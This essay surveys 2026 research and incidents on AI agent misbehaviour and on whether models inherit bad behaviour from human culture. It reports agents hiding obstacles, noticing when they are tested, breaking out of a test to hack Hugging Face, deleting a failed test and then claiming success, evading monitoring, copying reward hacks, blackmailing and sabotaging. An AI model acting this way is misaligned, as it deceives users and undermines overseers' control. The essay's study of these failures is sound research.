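The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to the models' system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), which Zvi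 Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Its 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker could therefore come from an honest agent or from one that recognizes when it is being tested, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Failing to mention a missing file is much less serious than blackmail, but it leaves the user with a neat and false account of what the agent did.

Staged tests can also make a model look worse than its users will find it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) described tests in which another language model simulated the entire setting, so that no action had real effects. The testers asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, and in some of them it deceived software developers with invented identities. AISI had switched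 off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the results show what the model attempts rather than what it could accomplish after release. AISI designed the scenario after similar incidents had really happened, which makes it harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

### Outside the script

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. Stokel-Walker wrote that the agents in those tests had gone rogue "again" (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). AISI lists similar incidents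 at Anthropic and Meta.

These are the clearest cases so far of agents competently pursuing an unintended goal. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the attack took considerable skill. It was a real offence, like a student's break-in at the examiner's office, but its goal was modest and still some way from taking control.

Girard (2026), in *Agents*, counted five incidents in three weeks and thinks the press was wrong to describe three of them as hacks. In one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 found that it could reach a public website from inside its test, downloaded the benchmark's official files and read the solution. It never attempted the task, but it didn't break into anything. Girard adds that the fixes for all five problems were already public. That supports Farrell's complaint that AI companies neglect basic cybersecurity.

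However, these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which are about attacking systems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a wider range of situations. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, most of them from METR's own capability tests and Anthropic's system cards. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and METR believes most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

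METR also found that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. It judged that keeping a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. But METR gathered the original cases for a report covering February and March 2026, before the summer's incidents, and it says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or didn't disclose. Nor can a list of cases like this be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

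The best available figures on how often coding agents misbehave come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which examined 8,600 real sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success and severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions each (roughly 170), though some sessions may have contained both. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Just before the announcement, it had written in its reasoning that it had removed the test.

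The agent therefore had the right information but gave the user a wrong report. This behavior is hard to describe as a blurry summary failing on an unusual case, but it is also far from a plan to take control. Many employees have written similar reports, and the agent may have learned to do so from their example or from training that rewarded reports of success.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints from users so far. The complaints are unverified, and people seldom report that an agent behaved normally, so the total is a poor measure of how common the trouble is. The breakdown by category is more informative. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43.4% of complaints, while destructive actions account for 17.2% and reward hacking for 6.0% (a complaint can fall into several categories). The project's classifier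 rated about four in five complaints as involving minor damage or none, and 3.4% as severe. An overeager agent pursues its user's goal rather than a secret one, but it isn't bland either. It overestimates what the user would allow, as did the agent that moved the tax money to pay a roofer.

### Agents in teams

Companies increasingly use several agents together, and some failures appear only when agents work as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that all ran on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to make the program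 catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

In the final test, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, and no program could catch 27 of them within the budget. Doing so would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so at least half of the sepsis patients would go untreated. The agents knew about both the detection goal and the budget, and had to decide which mattered more.

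Teams of agents gave more weight to the money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the weakest two. But when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Even thorough testing of a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

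Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, a term the social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 to explain why a bystander is less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it would let patients die. Teams that did discover the problem were less likely to fix it, and their agents more often treated it as somebody else's job. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility can't fully explain the results.

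Neither of the two pictures predicts this failure. No agent in the team had a bad aim of its own, and the same model did much better alone, so ignorance doesn't explain it either. Each programmer stuck to its assigned part, which is usually what people want from an agent. The explanation, that members of an organisation notice a problem and leave it to a colleague, comes from the social sciences, as Farrell and colleagues might have hoped. But the *Science* article's account of large models doesn't cover models acting as members of an organisation.

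The remedy was also organisational. Letting the agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most effective change was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This result gives some experimental support to the institutional alignment that Evans and colleagues propose. The safety lead helped even though it ran on the same model as the other agents, presumably because the fault lay in the division of labour. It would help less with a fault that every copy of the model shared.

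The agents in that study shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines agents that serve different people but draw on the same limited resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs to run overnight, and the shared computing budget was too small to run all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 coordinator serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

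Many agents did nothing, although economists would expect agents in this position to take too much of the shared budget. When teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some agents wasted the budget on jobs that never finished, and agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent between about four and seven times a night. Opus 5 agents never did so, although the interference usually raised the group's score.

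In another setting, agents tried to get urgent patients into a fully booked clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team failed to book that patient, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts 57% of the time. It typically offered a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. That is the kind of bland response the framing leads one to expect, and plain instructions largely fixed it. When the team was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, its success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

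Agents in groups also pick up habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

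Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. This resembles overimitation, the human habit of copying even the useless steps of a procedure. It fits an account of models as technologies of transmission better than one of models as schemers, since a schemer would have little use for a trick that had just failed. However, the agents were transmitting a way to deceive whoever checks their work, and they kept it when the example was gone. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

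## Could dangerous behaviour be inherited from human culture?

People have written a great deal about machines that turn on their makers, and far more about humans who lie, blackmail and fight to stay alive. If a large model passes on what people have written, it may pass on these behaviours too. Unwanted behaviour already spread among the agents that copied a teammate's cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

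The cultural-technology framing may predict some rogue behaviour, although Farrell and colleagues use it to argue that large models are the wrong kind of thing to go rogue. The framing also suggests that an agent could get a goal from a story, even if no user had given it that goal.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part. A hidden text introduces a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and the model continues it with the kind of thing such an assistant would say. They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who studies one part in advance. It starts with a wide range of characters who might have said the words so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They call this range a "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over possible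 characters.

Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot has to think of the object, and it answers that the object isn't alive, is smaller than a shoebox and belongs in a kitchen. A human player would have chosen an object at the start, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. When the user gives up, the chatbot names a teaspoon. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a corkscrew, which fits just as well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for students who think chatbots are authorities that look up facts.

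Like the object, the character is only partly determined by what has been said so far. An hour of polite conversation rules out many characters, but not a polite assistant who would lie under pressure. On this account, the model hasn't settled on an honest or a dishonest assistant, because nothing in the conversation has yet required it to.

Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could commit to an object by recording it in a monologue the user can't see. Reasoning models now routinely write such monologues, so a modern agent can commit to a role or a plan more firmly than the chatbots of 2023 could.

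### The rogue AI as a stock character

The characters a language model can play come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a suitably prompted model will play the rejected lover. For the same reason, it will play the AI that attacks people to protect itself, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Human characters also want to survive, and most first-person text on the internet was written by people, who have lives to lose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would "probably choose my own".

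In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell quotes the passage about the lover and the rogue AI and calls the paper it comes from the best short account he knows of what language models do. He adds that clichés are, almost by definition, over-represented in the training text. He sees much of the later training as an attempt to keep the model on one narrative track. This can have odd results, as when efforts to make the chatbot Grok less "woke" produced "MechaHitler". He thinks such episodes don't reveal a model's true self, because it has none. He uses the passage to explain how models animate culture and draws no conclusion from it about catastrophe.

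Shanahan and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a chatbot which talks about survival has no agenda of its own, but they warn against taking much comfort from this. If an agent can send email or use a bank account, a user whom it tricks into sending money loses that money whether or not the agent was playing a role. Role-played deceit can also be skilful. They imagine a model prompted to play a crooked car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to tell each customer a different lie.

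Tools also make a role harder to abandon. In a chat, a user who gets a menacing reply can generate another, which may be mild. But once an agent has sent an email, nobody can regenerate it, and it stays in the agent's context. If a character has just threatened an executive, the most plausible next step in the story may be to carry out the threat. The loop that keeps an agent working toward a goal from one step to the next can therefore also keep it in a role.

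All this applies most clearly to base models. Shanahan and colleagues said it was unclear how well their account applies to models after reinforcement learning. They also cited Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that some training on human feedback made models more likely to say they wanted to survive.

### The character called the Assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to finished products. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model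 continued with "making paperclips". The prompt implied a secret goal, so this doesn't show that the model had one. But Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training encouraged this particular goal, which is a cliché of writing about AI.

Their account also explains why narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. Models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly plants security flaws is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. Wang and others (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found a pattern inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this wider misbehaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

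One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest version of the role-play account, in which there is nothing behind the roles. They wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin toss would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a harmless probability problem or a request for help poisoning a city's water, and let the model finish the message. It wrote that the coin had come up for the harmless task 88% of the time and for the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model was usually about equally likely to write either outcome. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues can't tell whether the character had influenced the user's lines or the model itself had acquired preferences.

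### Changing what a model reads

If bad behaviour comes from culture, changing the training texts should change it, whereas behaviour that comes from reward should appear whatever the texts contain. Researchers can never test this completely. They can remove stories about AI from the training text, but a model could still learn blackmail from detective novels, and removing all deceit would mean discarding much of human writing.

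*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data differed only in its material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text from which a filter had removed about 9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI and of sinister machines such as HAL 9000. Others were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted.

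Tice and colleagues then gave the models questions with two possible answers. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before and after further training on good conversations and preferred answers. For the second figure, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

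| What the model read about AI | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Ordinary text with most AI content removed | 31% | 28% |
| Added stories of bad AI conduct, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Added stories of bad AI conduct, in the last tenth only | 67% | 42% |
| Added stories of good AI conduct, throughout | 9% | 9% |

Ordinary writing about AI made the base model worse. Documents about bad conduct seem to have had little effect when spread throughout pretraining, since the 51% result is close to chance, but about a tenth as many had a clear effect when placed near the end. Adding examples of good conduct worked much better than leaving out writing about AI. For anyone who fears that warnings about rogue AI will help produce it, adding such examples is therefore a better remedy than asking people to stop writing the warnings.

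The invented documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so part of the improvement may come from training on those specific scenarios. That can't explain all of it, because good examples also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on textbook questions that had no matching documents. Still, choosing an answer is much easier than resisting a temptation during a long task, and the models were too small to act as agents.

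The strangest result is in the third row of the table. The model trained throughout on text about bad conduct behaved better after further training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A model can learn about a vice without acquiring it, and a theory in which bad stories simply produce bad models can't explain this result.

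### What survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of text about AIs behaving well, another on the same amount about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

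On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In most of the chat tests, good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one without documents. In tests of agents, the averages did not differ significantly. More reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the documents did, and it improved the scores on every chat test except blackmail. These results therefore show that the influence of the documents faded, but not that reward caused misbehaviour.

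Anthropic had more success with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional executive. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when the model had tools and was placed in a dramatic scenario, it acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged fictional cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

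They then trained a base model on stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories was specifically about the temptations in the tests, but sabotage of the cancer research fell from over 65% to around 45%, according to IFLScience. Training on more stories, and on documents about the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples of an AI simply declining similar temptations cut the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it explained its ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%.

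The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers. This difference in training may explain part of the difference between the two companies' results, though the documents differed too. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it.

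Earlier training text can determine what a model learns from later examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. They trained one version of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and another version on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both versions then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for models' values in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

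But the effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the first version followed the charter 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would have been a poor way to predict its choices.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the influence of the charter documents. In a separate experiment with a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning. The reward couldn't have favoured profit, because both motives led to the same choices in training. Perhaps finding the cheapest crew was easier to learn than applying the charter's seven rules. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and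 then chose profit.

### Text and reward together

Reward can train a system to pursue outcomes even when it has no human stories or other culture to imitate. Marks and colleagues cite game-playing networks that started from random settings, saw no human games, and learned to win at chess, shogi and Go, playing better than any person.

For language models, the two explanations are harder to separate. In the experiment with checkpoints of o3, reward had made the model more sensitive to its grader, but the model's information about what the grader would reward came from text.

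In one experiment, Anthropic's models learned to cheat on programming tests, a form of reward hacking, and then misbehaved elsewhere. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers gave models documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character. Reward had taught the models to cheat, but what they had absorbed about cheats determined whether the cheating led to wider misbehaviour. Reward can also improve character. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found broad improvements beyond the areas they had trained.

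Current evidence therefore favours an explanation that combines culture and reward. Culture probably accounts for much of the dramatic misconduct, such as blackmail by an AI that is about to be shut down. Reward during training is the more likely source of routine cheating and false reports of success. In a later study of simulated deployments, Anthropic described agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, which resembles ordinary workplace dishonesty more than science fiction. But the training text also contains accounts of workplace dishonesty, so the style of a misdeed is only weak evidence of its origin.

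The source of the behaviour matters because the remedies differ. Training on better stories takes few resources and seems to help where safety training has gaps, but it won't fix a grader that rewards cheating. Reward may also become more important as developers do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted models' behaviour at least as well at the end of 2025 as at the start, even though reinforcement learning had grown substantially. But they think it plausible that much more of it could teach a model to pursue goals that don't belong to any character.

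## Can a technology of transmission make discoveries?

An AI system with bad aims would be much less dangerous if it could do only what people already know how to do. Known attacks still hurt people, but defenders can prepare for them. A software company can patch the security holes it has heard of, and customs officers can look out for the ingredients of familiar weapons. Nobody can prepare in the same way for an attack that a machine invents. The fourth premise of the argument for rogue-agent risk also depends on invention, because an AI that couldn't find better ways to build AI couldn't take over the research that improves AI.

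Yiu and colleagues call language models "efficient and powerful imitation engines" but "not innovators themselves". They accept that models can take small steps within existing knowledge, but expect them to do badly on problems unlike those in their training text. Farrell and colleagues make the milder prediction that models will be least accurate in rare or new situations. Both claims are about the models of their time, and the title of Yiu and colleagues' 2023 paper ends with "(Yet)".

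### Why smoothing favours the ordinary answer

Shalizi gives a statistical reason to expect this. A plain record of past text could not supply a response to a new prompt, but a language model can because it treats different contexts as similar and draws on all of them, which statisticians call smoothing. The part of the network called attention determines how similar two contexts are for this purpose.

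Suppose someone asks a model how to grow tomatoes on a balcony at 2,000 metres. The training text contains one good account of gardening at that height and 500 accounts of gardening on ordinary balconies. If the model gives the mountain account a weight of 1 and each ordinary account a weight of 0.05, the ordinary accounts make up 25 of the total weight of 26, or 96%, so the gardener will mostly get advice for ordinary balconies. Borrowing from similar cases lets the model answer the question, but it also biases the answer towards the most common case.

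Shalizi concludes that the models will supply "stored and accumulated intellect" rather than creative intelligence. He takes the distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, whose example was the alphabet. Inventing it took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned to use it.

The weak point in this argument is the word "similar". A model that matches the question to other texts about balconies will give poor advice. But one that has learned to match on strong sun and cold nights will draw on accounts of farming in the Andes, and its advice may be good even if nobody has written about tomatoes on a mountain balcony. Smoothing over deep similarities can therefore apply an idea in a field where no one has used it. Shalizi himself lists extrapolating as well as interpolating among the things the models do with human text. Smoothing also describes what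 a model is likely to produce in one attempt, which matters less when a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the best.

Farrell's second reason, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, is that a model learns from text about the world rather than from the world itself. It therefore can't experiment as a child does when dropping a cup to see whether it breaks. He describes stock phrases and conventions as the remains of other people's experiments.

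### Teapots and blickets

Yiu and colleagues tested these ideas with two kinds of experiment. In one, a person has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round bottom to trace. As a control, the researchers also asked which of the three objects goes best with a compass, and there the right answer is the ruler.

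The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults. The models read the problems as text. Because the order of the options affected the models' answers, the researchers gave each model every problem six times, once in each possible order.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
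|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the 9% in the last row shows a strong bias toward the wrong object, as one would expect from a system that answers by association. GPT-4's result is harder to interpret. It scored nine points below the children, but the standard errors that Yiu and colleagues report are large enough that this gap could be due to chance.

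The date of the comparison also mattered a good deal. The May preprint of *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) did not include GPT-4. By October the researchers had added it, and the gap between the children and the best model had shrunk from 26 points to 9. They couldn't tell whether training on images or human feedback explained GPT-4's improvement.

The other experiment used a blicket detector, a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes any one blicket will start the machine (an OR rule), and sometimes it takes a combination (an AND rule). Both the machine and the word are made up, so nobody can solve the puzzle by remembering what people say about blickets. Four-year-olds who played freely with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start it.

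The researchers then described the children's observations in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did not find the right rules. Two reinforcement learning programs also struggled, although they had trained on every possible rule beforehand. But the comparison between children and language models was uneven, because the children had chosen their own tests and the models had only descriptions of them. Some models cited the researchers' earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers, which is retrieving information rather than reasoning about causes.

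### The blicket test three years later

Later researchers let the models choose their own tests. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the detector into a text game in which a model could put objects on the machine or take them off. The models, including GPT-4o, usually handled OR rules but did badly with AND rules, especially when there were eight objects. Some explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random. Most made mistakes even when the researchers gave them a perfect set of observations.

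Human adults have the same weakness. When the evidence points to an AND rule, four-year-olds tend to recognize it, while adults tend to infer an OR rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this habit from text that adults wrote. If so, the models are a good example of a technology of transmission, since they acquired an adult bias along with adult knowledge.

Gopnik and Yiu took part in the next retest, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make prior knowledge less useful and let people and models experiment with four objects. To succeed, a player had to name the exact set of nexioms and the rule. With the AND rule, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 games, and 34 of 51 adults succeeded. With the OR rule, GPT-5 succeeded in all 24 games, and 48 of 51 adults did. The other models were much less reliable.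 OpenAI's o4-mini solved 6 of the 24 AND games, and DeepSeek's chat model solved one.

Samiei and colleagues stress that models explore less efficiently than the best people. GPT-5 needed an average of 10.4 tests in the AND games it won, while the six best adults needed 8.5 in theirs. But the average successful adult needed 11.2, slightly more than GPT-5, which was also more accurate than the typical adult. The study did not include children, and nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison between children and models with the newest models.

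One of its experiments also helps explain why the models of 2023 did so badly. Some participants proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Under the AND rule, only 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who saw the results of their own tests. It helps to get an answer to the question one has just asked. A model that reads a transcript of a child's game gets no such answers, unlike a model that uses tools in a loop.

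Other recent studies find similar strengths and weaknesses. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* tested models on a computer game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but the reasoning model o1 did not. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* reports that long reasoning greatly improves the conclusions models draw from evidence but only modestly improves their choice of what evidence to gather. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) reports that models match or exceed human efficiency at discovering causes when a puzzle is in text but do worse when it includes pictures. They also need time in each new setting before they can use a structure learned elsewhere, whereas people use it from their first attempt.

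These results are consistent with part of the 2023 claim, since choosing a good experiment still seems harder for models than interpreting one. But the unqualified claim that models can't discover a new causal rule was already false of GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed several times.

### From finding proofs to making them

In October 2025, OpenAI said that a model had solved ten open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already published. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts how, seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample that settled a question Erdős had asked in 1946. This time Bloom helped write the paper that verified the result. Only the first episode was transmission, and a librarian with enough patience could have found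 the same solutions.

OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on problems from geometry to cryptography. Each came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Willison (2026) observed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports the number as about 4,000.

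The success rate was therefore about 9%, on problems that specialists had failed to solve, some for decades. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports that the model tried each problem once, for about three hours. The model also made mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript on which the other two depended.

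Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains the underlying problem with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three of the switches, and at least one of them must be in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with the number of switches, whatever method is used.

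OpenAI's model found an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, and an Anthropic model independently did the same, as Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. For *n* switches, Aaronson puts the running time of OpenAI's algorithm at roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). The divisor √log *n* grows without limit, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it grows very slowly. It is about 2.6 for a thousand switches and 3.7 for a million, so the discovery matters much more to theory than to practical problems such as scheduling.

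Earlier in October, the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman had refuted two conjectures that were about 50 years old, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. One conjecture concerns checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers believed that for *n* numbers, no method could do much better than *n*² steps. Aaronson reports that the new method takes about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps, which would save only about 1% of the work for a million numbers.

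A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was found with AI in November. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes the "exotic" spheres that the model constructed. They can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere by stretching and crumpling, but not by a matching that is smooth everywhere.

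### What was new in one proof

To see what kind of novelty a model is capable of, it helps to look at one proof that a specialist has analyzed in detail, since a list of famous problems doesn't show this. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had been working on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI's October release included a proof of it, and she spent the following weeks trying to understand how the proof worked.

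The conjecture is about equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, in which the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If each variable is a clock, each equation gives the number of hours by which one clock is ahead of another. When all the equations are consistent, one can solve them by setting the first clock to any hour and following the equations from clock to clock. But if one equation in a hundred is wrong, an error early in the chain will throw off every clock after it. The conjecture is that, even when some setting satisfies 99% of the equations, it can be NP-hard to find a setting that satisfies even 1%. NP-hard means that a fast method for doing this would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody expects to solve quickly.

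Proofs of this kind translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. They replace each possible answer to the old problem with a long coded list, then add equations that compare entries two at a time, so that a false list will violate many of the equations. Specialists have often used the long code, which lists the value of every yes-or-no function of the answer. The list has 256 entries for a three-bit answer and 2¹⁰²⁴ for a ten-bit answer.

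Moshkovitz says the innovation is a new code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is old and much shorter than the long code. It records only whether various sums of the answer's bits are odd or even, which takes 1,024 entries for ten bits. Noise tests are also familiar. They check whether entries at slightly different positions agree. The two are hard to combine because changing a few bits can easily turn an odd sum into an even one. The model combined them using a strange recursive construction. The proof also contains a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one and a trick with harmonic numbers, and Moshkovitz considers both interesting in themselves.

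A defender of the cultural-technology framing could fairly call this recombination, since the parts have names that specialists know. Yet specialists had known those parts for decades. When Moshkovitz first read the proof, she wrote to her husband that the code was "some alien craziness", neither the long code nor a shorter variant researchers had tried. She still thought there might be a more natural proof using another code. If this counts as recombination, then being able only to recombine doesn't much limit what a model can do.

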